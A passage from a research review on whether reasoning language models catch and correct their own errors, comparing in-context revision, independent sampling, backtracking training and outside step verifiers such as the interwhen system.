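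The count of open corrections depends on the judge and its instructions. Jia and Mu had a language model reclassify 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error, using four versions of the instructions. The share it labeled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. In a sample of 500, two human annotators tended to label continuations silent that had originally been labeled self-correction. But they agreed in every case on whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer.

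With hidden correction, a step verifier can be right to reject a step that the model would have corrected anyway. The distilled model would usually have given the right answer despite "3 + 4 = 6", so a retry would use more tokens without improving accuracy. A verifier would therefore look wasteful in a test that plants slips in easy problems. On ordinary traces, however, the final answer nearly always followed the wrong conclusion, so a verifier would seldom reject an error that the model was going to correct silently. Anyone who wants to audit the reasoning or train another model on it also needs the false step removed, even if the answer is right.

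### Starting from a bad line of thought

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested disruptions more severe than a single arithmetic slip, which leaves most of the reasoning intact. They used four kinds of text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and reasoning about the right question that ended in a wrong answer. They first asked distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters whether each text was helpful, then put the same text at the start of each model's reasoning trace and let the model continue.

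The larger models identified irrelevant text almost perfectly, but all the models were poor at identifying reasoning that was on topic but wrong. They were much worse at recovering when such text was inserted into their own reasoning. In the most extreme case, accuracy fell 92% from its original level. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In two other model families, larger models also did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse.

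The team read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these short irrelevant openings. In 28 of them, the model carried on with the wrong topic. Yet in 29 of the 30, it stopped at least once to reconsider something, such as a step in the wrong problem. Stopping to reconsider is therefore weak evidence that a model has noticed what is wrong.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, object that this setup resembles a prompt attack, because none of the inserted text comes from the model's own reasoning on the question. They started instead from correct traces by nine reasoning models. They cut each trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, altered or added a step and had the same model continue eight times. The insertions included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and a paragraph from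 Wikipedia. On most problems, most of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Recovery was better in larger models and worse after early insertions. Even after five wrong steps in succession, with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy.

These results probably overstate how well the models handle their own mistakes, because the researchers kept only problems that every model had solved, and cutting the traces at 70% left a lot of correct reasoning in place. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models also wrote traces 9% to 32% longer, and the ninth wrote almost five times as much.

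Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from what precedes the error. In von Recum and colleagues' test, the model can return to its own sound work on the right question, which it can't do in Yang and colleagues' test. Style also matters. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace without adding an error, accuracy fell more consistently than with any other change. The paraphrases were more assertive, and the model expressed doubt in under 8% of the sentences that followed one, compared with about 15% in ordinary traces. That might also explain why Phan and colleagues saw so few open corrections in the distilled models, which may have kept up the tone of GPT-5's short, confident openings.

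Reasoning models have also become better at locating errors when asked. Von Recum and colleagues found that, on Tyen and colleagues' error-finding benchmark, QwQ-32B identified the first wrong step in 90.3% of the arithmetic chains, compared with 44.0% for the older GPT-4. On word sorting, the figures were 53.2% and 35.0%. Wrong steps are evidently much easier to find in some tasks than in others.

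### Why an error survives

Tsui suggests that models can correct their own errors but nothing triggers them to do so. To test this, Tsui averaged the difference between a model's internal activations when an error was in its own reply and when it was in the user's message. Subtracting this average while the model processed its own error made both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more errors. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it appears to work through a different mechanism.

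Two further studies looked for an internal error signal, with different results. Phan and colleagues compared activations in runs where a model recovered from a planted error with activations in ordinary runs. Adding the difference, which they call a critique vector, raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%. It helped much less on ordinary problems. Across four models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, it raised accuracy in five of twelve comparisons, lowered it in one and left it unchanged in six. Most of the AIME gains amount to one problem each.

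In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models had made themselves. They trained a simple classifier on a model's activations to predict whether its trace had reached a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the classifier ranked a random wrong trace as more suspect than a random right one 95% of the time, although the model rated its confidence in wrong traces at 4.55 out of 5. But steering the model with this signal raised accuracy by at most 4 points. They conclude that the signal indicates when reasoning has gone wrong but doesn't provide a way to fix it.

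Li distinguishes deep errors, which are mistakes in setting up the problem or in the logic, from shallow ones, which are slips in calculation. Li proposes this distinction to explain why DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of three non-reasoning models, corrected only 16.7% of its wrong answers when asked to check them, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and Claude 3 Haiku 29.1%. By the models' own classification, 77% of DeepSeek-Chat's errors were deep, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's.

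The hypothesis is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and the confidence intervals for all three correction rates overlap. Claude 3 Haiku also fits the hypothesis poorly, because it had the highest correction rate even though 63% of its errors were deep. The contrast between planted slips and real errors in the work of Tsui and of Phan and colleagues supports the hypothesis better, although neither study sorted its errors by depth.

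A third explanation is that errors persist because later tokens attend to the faulty ones, so text written after an error tends to agree with it. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to turn this into a theorem. They represent each generation step by a matrix that describes how a small disturbance in the model's internal state carries over to the next step. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect over the whole trace, and the largest absolute value among the product's eigenvalues, ρ, indicates whether a disturbance grows or fades. In the simplest case, a disturbance that grows by 1% per step is about 2.7 times its original size after 100 steps, while one that shrinks by 1% per step falls to about 37%. They claim that the self-correction blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1.

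Petrova and Vejsiu's argument has serious gaps. A disturbance that grows might become easier to detect, not harder. The theory also treats an error in the user's message as a different kind of object from an error in the reply, but the same attention layers process both. For "Wait" to remove the blind spot, the word's effect must exceed (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The theory predicts a blind spot only when ρ is at least 1, but this threshold is then zero or negative, so any word at all should remove the blind spot. To match Tsui's result, Petrova and Vejsiu set ρ to 0.95, where their own theorem predicts no blind spot.

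The paper's data are also inconsistent. It reports an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% for four models, the same as Tsui's average for 14, but the rates it lists for the individual models average 35.7%. The paper also claims to derive Li's hypothesis, but it uses "depth" to mean the position of an error in the trace, whereas Li means the kind of error. The idea that faulty text sustains an error remains reasonable, but this theory adds little support to it.

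### What an instruction to check can achieve

A checker that runs alongside a model can sometimes identify what is wrong with a step. But if the model can correct errors and just doesn't do so unprompted, telling it to check the step should be enough to fix any error it could correct in someone else's text. This was enough for planted errors in ordinary models. Reasoning models already prompt themselves, so they should gain less, and they do. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after a wrong step in logic problems, the share of problems that models solved in most continuations rose by less than 1 percentage point. When they added it after an unrelated line of thought, the share rose by 7 to 21 points, which suggests that the models are slower to notice they have strayed from the question than to notice a false step.

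If the remaining errors are deep, the instruction should fix slips but not misunderstandings, and it should help less as models improve. In the closest test, Yuan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B for a revision only after a wrong answer. Even so, accuracy rose only from 60% to 61% for the 3B model and from 70% to 71% for the 7B model, which means revision fixed about 3% of the wrong answers. Neither is a reasoning model, and the prompt did not identify a specific step to revise.

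Pointing a model to a step helps only if the error is there. Li had models locate an error themselves and then gave them that location as a hint. The correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek-Chat improved from 5 of 30 errors corrected to 8, although the paper's abstract says that hints hurt all the models.

If faulty text sustains the error, the instruction should work best early and should never work as well as removing the text. Jiang and colleagues found that warnings mostly fail after the first solution, which fits this prediction. Yang and colleagues' results also fit it. They added "But wait, let me think again" after the misleading reasoning. When that reasoning was a complete trace that answered the question wrongly or answered an altered question, the added phrase raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but to at most about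 half of what the models scored without the misleading reasoning.

Resampling does little when a model has misread the problem, but it has a good chance of working when the error persists only because the model is building on text it has already written. In Yuan and colleagues' data, twelve new samples from the 3-billion-parameter model included a right answer for 88% of problems, so at least one new sample was right for at least 70% of the problems the model had first got wrong.

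## Revising in context compared with drawing fresh samples

Drawing twelve new samples uses about twelve times as many tokens as one answer. The model could instead spend those tokens checking and revising its first attempt, and simple arithmetic shows how much the choice could matter.

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7, regardless of the others. A full attempt succeeds with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so one success takes about 1,250 attempts on average, or 25,000 sampled steps. If something catches each wrong step immediately and the model redraws it, each step takes 1/0.7 draws on average, and the whole solution takes about 29 sampled steps.

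Most of that saving remains even if the error is found late. If the model always finishes its attempt, then learns where the first error was and resumes from there, it writes about 110 steps on average. That is nearly four times as many as with immediate detection, but less than half a percent of 25,000. The saving comes from locating the error, and the step count is the same whether the model or an outside verifier locates it.

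The example favors revision because it assumes that error detection is perfect and that a redrawn step is as likely to be right as any other. Independent sampling also needs a way to recognize the right answer when it appears, since a majority vote would be useless with only one right answer among 1,250.

### A theory of search within one context

Wolf and colleagues ask when a model can get this kind of saving by reading its own failed attempts. In their theory, the model starts with a "prior", the probability it gives each possible next step before any reflection. After a failed attempt, a reflection identifies one step as wrong. The model then applies the penalty described earlier, lowering that step's score after that prefix by η. It tries again from the beginning or from a prefix it has already written, with the whole history still in context.

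Which step the reflection identifies as wrong matters most. Ruling out the first wrong step removes every path that continues from it, rather than just one complete attempt among a huge number.

The main theorem gives the number of attempts that are enough to find a correct solution with probability at least 1 − δ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and for a problem with one correct solution, it is

nWm + (nW/(pη)) · log(1/γ) + (1/p²) · log(1/δ).

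Here n is the maximum number of steps, and W is the maximum number of possible next steps at any point. If every step so far is correct, the model gives a correct next step a probability of at least γ. A reflection identifies the earliest wrong step with probability p, but only after m failed attempts have included that step.

The middle term reflects how the search works. There are at most nW ways to leave the correct path. Each wrong step needs roughly log(1/γ)/η penalties before the model almost never chooses it, and each well-aimed penalty takes about 1/p attempts. The first term adds the m failures that each wrong step may need before the model can recognize it, and the last term allows for bad luck.

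The logarithm makes a large difference when the right step is unlikely. Suppose the right step has a probability of 1% and a single wrong alternative has the other 99%. Independent sampling takes 100 draws on average to hit the right step. With η = 1, five penalties reduce the odds of the wrong step from 99 to about 0.67, which gives the right step a 60% chance.

The number of steps makes an even larger difference. If the 20-step problem grew to 40 steps, the expected number of independent attempts would rise from 1,250 to about 1.6 million, while the theorem's bound would roughly double. But the bound applies only to the number of attempts. Each failure lengthens the history, so each new attempt takes more attention computation than the last, an increase that independent samples avoid.

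### Late criticism and misplaced praise

Revising in context loses its advantage over drawing independent samples if reflections find errors too late. Suppose reflections identify only wrong steps in the second half of an attempt until none are left there, and every wrong prefix in the first half can continue in at least two ways. Wolf and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct first step then stays the same for the first 2^(n/2) attempts at an n-step problem, or 1,024 attempts when n is 20. This is because a wrong first step leads to at least that many different wrong steps past the midpoint, and each reflection rules out only one of them.

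Shorter delays do less damage, provided the reflections move back toward the original error as they rule out the steps that follow it. If a reflection can be up to Δ steps late, the middle term of the bound grows by a factor of 1 + W + … + W^Δ. With three possible next steps (W = 3), a delay of two steps multiplies the term by 13 and a delay of five multiplies it by 364.

A model might also reinforce steps that look right, but reinforcing a wrong step by mistake lowers its chance of a correct solution. With two equally likely steps and η = 1, reinforcing the wrong one cuts the chance of choosing the right one from 50% to 27%. Wolf and colleagues conclude that ruling out wrong steps is more robust than reinforcing right ones.

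The proof supports only part of this conclusion, because mistakenly criticizing the right step would do exactly the same damage. The paper does show that the search can absorb some mistaken criticism. If reflections flag each correct step at most d times, the amount of extra search grows in proportion to d. There is no matching result for mistaken praise, so the asymmetry between the two is plausible but unproven.

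### Why outcome-based training might lead to this rule

Another theorem covers how a model should make its next attempt if each reflection judges a step correctly with probability p, where p is above one half. By Bayes' rule, a criticism should multiply the odds that the step is right by (1 − p)/p, which is the same as lowering the step's score by η = log(p/(1 − p)). A penalty of η = 1 therefore suits reflections that are right about 73% of the time, and less reliable reflections should carry a smaller penalty.

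Wolf and colleagues link this to outcome-based reinforcement learning by treating training as gradually adding attempts to the end of a trace. They acknowledge that this captures only one feature of real training, which is that traces tend to get longer. The theorem describes the best possible next attempt but doesn't show that training finds it.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that training with a reward for correct final answers and a penalty for length teaches a model to backtrack in finite time. Supervised fine-tuning on only the shortest correct paths doesn't, which makes sense because those paths contain no wrong turns to return from. The paper also proves that fine-tuning on traces from the reinforcement-trained model passes on the ability to backtrack efficiently.

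### Tests on real traces

The theory assumes that the model gives every correct step some probability, can eventually find early errors, and acts on its own criticism. It also assumes that the model never resumes from a prefix it has rejected. Wolf and colleagues tested parts of this on small models.

In the first test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to find one error planted in arithmetic chains and equations. It often named the right step and occasionally a later one. This result supports the assumption about early errors, but only for a model told to look for an error in a tidy solution.

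They next took traces on AIME 2025 from two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They cut each trace about every 1,000 tokens and had the model answer immediately, 100 times per cut. In successful traces, the share of right answers usually climbed toward 100% through several gains. In unsuccessful ones, it fluctuated but stayed low. Some of this contrast is automatic, because a trace that ends in the right answer must finish with a high share.

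The change in the chance of a right answer from one "wait" to the next is more informative. Most changes were small, some were for the worse, and a few were large improvements. When the team forced explicit rounds of reflection, the share of right answers sometimes rose from under 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while in other traces it fell or stayed the same. So even if reflection rarely corrects an answer on average, a few reflections can greatly improve the chance of a right one.

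The assumption about rejected prefixes often fails. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model always chose the most likely token, 83% of its traces that never reached the right answer returned to an approach it had already rejected. With ordinary sampling, 48% did. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44% and 28%. These loops may be a symptom as well as a cause of failure, since a model that can't generate a better approach has little else to try. A controlling program can prevent these loops because it chooses where generation resumes.

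### Small models trained with and without backtracking

Qin and colleagues compared the two strategies directly by training small transformers from scratch on Countdown and hard Sudoku puzzles. A program solved each puzzle by depth-first search, which follows one sequence of choices until it fails and then returns to an earlier choice. One model learned from the full record of the search, including the dead ends, while the other learned only from the solutions, with the dead ends removed.

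At test time, the backtracking model wrote one search of up to 4,096 tokens, and the direct model sampled many short solutions. The team matched the two on arithmetic operations rather than tokens, so the comparison counted the extra attention computation that long traces require. The direct model did better throughout on 200 new Countdown puzzles, while the backtracking model did better on Sudoku.

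Qin and colleagues found two reasons the backtracking model lost to the direct model on Countdown. One is that it copied a mediocre search program, which had solved only 57% of the training puzzles. Where the program had made many mistakes, the model tended to make many too. The direct model could find better routes and usually needed fewer than ten attempts on the puzzles it solved. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped the backtracking model, but not enough to overtake the direct one.

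The other cause is that the training traces spelled out every step, so the model never learned to do part of the work internally. When the team left one intermediate step out of the traces, the model solved 124 of the 200 puzzles instead of 102, comparable to the direct model.

The researchers attribute the different result on Sudoku to depth. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. Independent attempts become much less efficient as the number of steps grows, as in the 20-step example. To test this explanation, the researchers joined two Countdown puzzles into one, which shrank the direct model's lead and sometimes reversed it. They also filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, which reduced the backtracking model's lead in the 38-million-parameter version but had an unclear effect in a smaller version.

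After outcome-based reinforcement learning, the Countdown backtracking model's accuracy rose from 51% to nearly 70% at full length. This was well above the search it had learned from, and its mistakes no longer closely matched that search's. The direct model also improved, solving over 40% of puzzles on the first attempt, but its samples became so similar that drawing more of them helped little. Backtracking's earlier loss to the direct model on Countdown is therefore weak evidence against backtracking learned through reinforcement learning. Still, the improved backtracking model only reached about the same accuracy as the direct model had with many samples before reinforcement learning.

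The direct model also benefited from an external checker. Qin and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of its samples was right, which assumes a perfect checker that uses no compute. That is reasonable for Countdown, where checking an answer takes three arithmetic operations. When they took the most common solution instead, accuracy stayed close to that of a single sample, partly because many Countdown puzzles have several valid solutions. The backtracking model had to check its attempts in its own trace, and those tokens counted toward its compute. So the comparison favors independent sampling with an exact check of complete answers, but it didn't include a step verifier.

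### Prompted reflection at equal token cost

Most methods that have a model reconsider its answer also make it write more, and extra tokens can raise accuracy without any reflection. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) controls for this by comparing each method with a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens. For each question, Mirzaei drew 16 independent solutions, then repeatedly took random subsets of them to estimate the vote's accuracy at each token count. Each method's token count included every critique, reflection and check.

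The tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. The table gives the results for the 7-billion model. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and rewrites its answer three times. In forced Reflexion, it reflects on its attempt and tries again, also three times. In self-selected best-of-8, it draws eight answers and picks one.

| Benchmark and method | Tokens per question | Accuracy (%) | Majority vote at the same cost (%) |
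|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one chain of thought | 291 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| GSM8K, Self-Refine | 1,374 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| GSM8K, forced Reflexion | 1,885 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| GSM8K, self-selected best-of-8 | 2,282 | 90.7 | 93.2 |
| MATH-500, one chain of thought | 543 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| MATH-500, Self-Refine | 2,627 | 66.7 | 73.0 |
| MATH-500, forced Reflexion | 3,206 | 63.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH-500, self-selected best-of-8 | 4,335 | 71.3 | 73.7 |

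Self-Refine used almost five times as many tokens as a single chain of thought and reached exactly the same accuracy. In Mirzaei's 36 comparisons across all models and methods, no method was significantly better than the vote. Ten results were significantly worse, six of them from the two smaller models, and in all ten the model was inspecting its own output. Only two of the ten remained significant after a stricter correction for all 36 tests.

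Best-of-8 allows a cleaner test, because one can compare a majority vote with the model's own choice on the same eight answers. The majority vote was better by 5 to 17 points in the smaller models, but by only 1 to 2 points at 7 billion parameters, which was not significant. The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model chose the majority answer more often. When it chose a different answer and one of the two was right, the majority answer was right at least two-thirds of the time. Reasoning models may judge better, as Feng and colleagues' self-scoring results suggest.

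Responses on MATH-500 were limited to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. This hurts a method that depends on one final response more than it hurts a vote. On the 109 questions where every response from the largest model contained a readable answer, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Best-of-8 went from 2.4 points behind the vote to 2.7 ahead. These questions were easier on average, so neither the full set nor this subset clearly gives the right comparison.

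Mirzaei's study doesn't settle the question for models trained to backtrack, because it tests ordinary chat models that are prompted to reflect. The smallest is so poor at judging its own answers that it accepted every first answer under the original version of Reflexion, which retries only when the model judges its answer to be wrong. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, such a model has a very low p, which training might raise.

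Trained backtracking can also begin much earlier than prompted reflection, which starts only after a complete answer. A reasoning model's samples already include its backtracking, so a majority vote over them combines revision in context with fresh sampling.

### A longer trace or more traces

Someone using a reasoning model can either extend one trace or draw several. Studies disagree about which works better, partly because they lengthen the trace in different ways.

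In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced small distilled DeepSeek-R1 models to keep reasoning by suppressing the end-of-reasoning marker and adding "Wait" each time a model was about to stop. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, a majority vote over several traces was up to 22% more accurate than one extended trace. This shows that pushing a model far past its natural stopping point is wasteful, but it provides little evidence about backtracking that a model does on its own.

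*L1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason at a requested length. A longer chain from these models almost always did better than a majority vote using the same number of tokens. The contrast with Ghosal and colleagues' results suggests that extra length helps when training has taught the model how to use it. The voting results came from a single random seed, though, so small differences are unreliable.

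Voting may also work better with short traces. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that starts several traces at once, stops the rest when the first three finish, and takes a vote among those three. With equal reasoning compute, this beat ordinary majority voting. The model may be having difficulty when a trace runs long, so stopping that trace can save tokens with little loss of accuracy.

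### Revising complete solutions

A model can also revise a finished solution in a new round of reasoning. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3, distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models on AIME 2025 and a set of 167 programming problems. The model received its last solution, or all its earlier ones, and answered again, up to eight times in a row. Independent sampling did better than revision with the same number of solutions. On the mathematics problems, simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix its mistakes.

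The gap remained when the team chose among the revised solutions by the same method they used for independent ones. Long inputs did not seem to cause it either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each problem, compared with 62.2% without it.

The most likely cause is that the model explores less when it can see its earlier solutions. Revised solutions resembled one another more than independent ones did, and some were word-for-word copies. On one AIME problem with the answer 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in both its seventh and eighth solutions, with nearly identical reasoning. Gu and colleagues also found attention patterns typical of copying, whether the earlier solutions were right or wrong. This copying is nearly the opposite of Wolf and colleagues' rule, in which a failed step becomes less likely after each failure. That rule requires a reflection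 that identifies the failure, and without one the old solution serves as an example to follow.

However, revision took less compute than fresh sampling for the same number of solutions, so the gap may be smaller at equal compute. The models reasoned for much less time when they could see earlier solutions, sometimes for under 2,000 tokens on average. They also couldn't see most of the earlier reasoning, because the context normally held only the solutions and at most a summary of the thinking behind them. The experiment therefore tests revision between answers, whereas a model that backtracks within one trace can draw on more of its earlier reasoning.

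Sharma and Chopra (2025) report the opposite result in *The Sequential Edge*. They tested five open models, comparing three, six or nine successive attempts with the same number of independent ones at an equal token budget. Successive attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where six successive attempts reached 76.7% and six independent ones reached 30.0%.

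Much of that gap may come from a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt, less than half of what DeepSeek-R1-0528 used on average before its first answer on AIME 2024. When an attempt reaches the limit, a successive attempt can continue where it stopped, while an independent attempt has to start over. Consistent with this explanation, the median advantage of successive attempts, calculated from the paper's table, was about 17 points on AIME problems and 2.5 points on GPQA-Diamond. Only two of the five models, the gpt-oss pair, are reasoning models, and their largest advantage on any benchmark was 16.7 points.

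### Problems that need a long chain

Some problems can't be split into short attempts. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) describe a graph of two separate paths, each with L links. The model has to say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. In a simplified version of chain of thought, each step can look up the neighbors of one point. With L = 20, a chain of 19 lookups always gets the answer, while any chain of nine or fewer is right exactly half the time. Voting over such short chains is no better than guessing, however many there are.

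A second kind of graph has a series of junctions, each with a short route and a route twice as long that can't be told apart in advance. Here the number of short chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. The team tested a distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on these graphs and found a range of chain lengths in which slightly shorter chains needed far more votes to compensate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly finds that voting cannot replace a chain of thought on tasks that require many steps in order.

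These results show that each attempt needs enough tokens to finish, which helps explain why a low token limit can make independent sampling look worse than it is. They don't show whether tokens beyond that minimum should go to revision or to new samples.

### When something reports the failure

Both approaches do better with reliable information about failure, but revision seems to need it more. In Gu and colleagues' main programming tests, the model received error messages from only a few public tests, and revision could get stuck on one error or stop too early when a wrong program passed all of those tests. When the team also provided errors from the hidden tests that determine the score, revision caught up with independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. This is a best case, because real users rarely have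 such complete tests.

In the same study, seeing earlier solutions helped when the model could write only one more. When it could write several and a checker chose among them, starting fresh worked better, which suggests that a group of answers benefits from variety.

A system can combine revision with fresh sampling by limiting how long it revises before it starts again. *ReAPO* (2026) compares independent samples with pairs of attempts, in which the model sees its first attempt and tries again if a verifier finds that the first failed. In tests of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on AIME 2025, independent samples did slightly better at very small budgets. At larger budgets, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent samples with about 1.7 times fewer responses. Success means that at least one response was right, so the comparison also assumes a reliable check of the final answer. The verifier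 only had to report that the answer was wrong, not locate the error.

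## Outside checks that run while a reasoning model thinks

A check that runs while a model is thinking can report where an error is before the model has built much on it. The results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that early warnings work much better than late ones.

This suggests that an outside program could detect and locate the error, and the model, which already backtracks, could repair it. If that works, training a model to backtrack could make a verifier more useful, because a model that readily drops a bad step can act on a warning.

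### How interwhen checks an unfinished trace

Bhat and colleagues built their system, interwhen, to work this way. One of their tests is Maze, in which the model reads a text map and answers a multiple-choice question, such as how many right turns the path to the exit takes. The system works as follows:

1. A monitoring program follows the trace and sets a checkpoint at every fortieth blank line.
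2. At a checkpoint, it copies the trace so far and starts a second run of the same model on the copy. A prompt asks this second run to list the moves found so far in a fixed format. The original run keeps thinking in the meantime.
3. A Python program compares the listed moves with the map, looking for moves through walls, wrong positions and miscounted turns.
4. If the program finds no violation, or the trace doesn't yet contain enough to decide, the original run continues undisturbed.
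5. If the program finds a violation, the monitor deletes everything the original run has written since the checkpoint, adds a message about the faulty move and lets the model resume. The message begins with "Wait", like the model's own reflections.
6. The system allows five corrections. If the trace fails again after that, it returns no solution.

Other tasks need different verifiers. SpatialMap consists of questions about compass directions between places, and ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles. For both, a constraint solver checks the model's claims against the facts given in the problem. Verina involves writing code or specifications in the programming language Lean, and Lean's compiler serves as the verifier.

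The check is not fully independent, because the model itself reads the trace in step 2. Extraction errors were rare on Maze, where 5 of about 12,000 extracted states were wrong and 15 were missing. But the state of a long, untidy proof would probably be harder to extract than a position in a maze, which is easy to write down.

### What the checks add on puzzles

On SpatialMap, interwhen raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B's thinking version from 74.7% to 84.7%, using 53% more tokens. Best-of-4, with the model as its own critic, reached only 74.9% with four times the usual tokens, and a tree search reached 75.6% with almost seven times. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote, which did better than self-selection in Mirzaei's tests of small models.

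In Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, interwhen raised accuracy from 95.0% to 97.2% while using 62% of the usual tokens. When the copied trace yields a correct expression, the monitor prompts the model to finish. Without that prompt, the model evidently keeps reasoning long after it has the answer, as Kang and colleagues also found.

To test whether checking the process matters, Bhat and colleagues also used the same verifiers on only the final answers and reran the model when an answer failed. Both checking methods allowed up to four attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent, with tokens as a percentage of an ordinary run in parentheses.

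| Task | Model alone | Checking answers only | Checking the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0 | 99.5 (106) | 99.5 (69) |
| Maze | 88.5 | 88.8 (100) | 97.9 (133) |
| SpatialMap | 74.7 | 74.8 (100) | 85.3 (154) |
| ZebraLogic | 95.5 | 99.5 (109) | 99.9 (112) |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | 79.2 | 97.4 (145) | 99.5 (117) |
| Verina, code | 56.1 | 64.0 (216) | 76.5 (226) |
| Verina, specifications | 25.4 | 33.3 (270) | 42.3 (279) |

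On Maze, checking answers used no more tokens than an ordinary run, so the answer check apparently never triggered a second attempt. The 9-point gap therefore shows only that it helps to have something to check, since a list of moves can reveal errors that a single option letter does not show. On Game of 24 and ZebraLogic, where the final answer is easy to check, most or all of the accuracy advantage disappears.

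On Verina, both methods retried and used similar amounts of compute, so the 12-point gap in code is better evidence for checking the process. But interwhen gave the model compiler errors and syntax hints, while the answer-only method, as the paper describes it, only ran the model again. Lean's syntax was harder for the model than the logic of the problems, so the hints may have contributed as much to the gap as the timing of the checks.

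In a follow-up analysis, the team replayed Maze traces with and without each message and made the model answer immediately. The first message raised the average probability of the right option from 0.40 to 0.88, and 203 of the 281 traces that received a message received only one. On SpatialMap, messages raised the probability by only 8 points on average. Some of the improvement may come from ruling out an option, because both tasks offer four options and some messages tell the model that its choice is wrong.

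On the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B scored 69.8% alone, and the thinking version, which backtracks, scored 79.2%. With interwhen on a single trace, both scored 90.6% (another table in the paper gives 92.2% for the thinking version). The checks added about 21 points to the ordinary model and 11 to the thinking model, so reasoning training roughly halved the verifier's contribution on these puzzles but did not make it unnecessary.

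A model also needs to be able to use the feedback. On the same puzzles, the small model gemma-4-E4B improved only from 23.4% to 29.2% with interwhen, well below the 43.8% it reached with best-of-4.

### Where the telecom gain comes from

The largest reported improvement is on customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. An agent must follow a telecom company's written policy while handling requests such as adding mobile data to an account. In the version without a live customer, interwhen raised the thinking model's score from 32.2% to 87.7% while using slightly fewer tokens.

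Checks based on the policy alone raised the score only to 42.1%. Bhat and colleagues then ran the model on ten training tasks, read the traces and added rules that the policy had left out, which raised the score to 71.1%. For example, the policy allowed a customer to add at most 2 gigabytes, while the benchmark required exactly 2. Finally, a small language model listed the actions each request required, and the system checked that the agent had completed them, which raised the score to 87.7%.

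About four-fifths of the gain came from information beyond the policy. A model could not discover by backtracking that "at most 2" means "exactly 2". The researchers built these rules from training tasks and tested them on others, so the gain is real, but it comes mostly from better instructions. A fairer baseline for the verifier would be a model with the same rules and checklist in its prompt.

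Stronger models also improved on these tasks, with GPT-5.4 mini going from 71.5% to 94.7%. On VitaBench, which involves booking travel to suit a user's plans, the gains were much smaller: 6.0 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.3 for GPT-5.4 mini and 2.7 for the full GPT-5.4, which went from 55.0% to 57.7%.

GPT-5.4's gain of 2.7 points was smaller mainly because the model had fewer failures to correct. The checks removed a similar share of each model's failures, about 7%, 6% and 6%, respectively. VitaBench's requirements also seem harder to turn into checks than the telecom rules, since even the weakest model gained little.

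### When a verifier stops helping

Bhat and colleagues use a simple probability model to work out when feedback helps. After each step, the trace is either correct or wrong. Without a verifier, a correct trace goes wrong at the next step with probability δ, and a wrong trace repairs itself with probability γ. Let q be the long-run probability that the trace is correct. In the long run, traces must go wrong as often as they recover, so δq = γ(1 − q), which gives

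q = γ/(γ + δ).

A verifier changes both rates. Suppose it detects a wrong trace with probability β, and the model repairs the trace after feedback with probability φ. A wrong trace then recovers with probability

r = βφ + (1 − β)γ.

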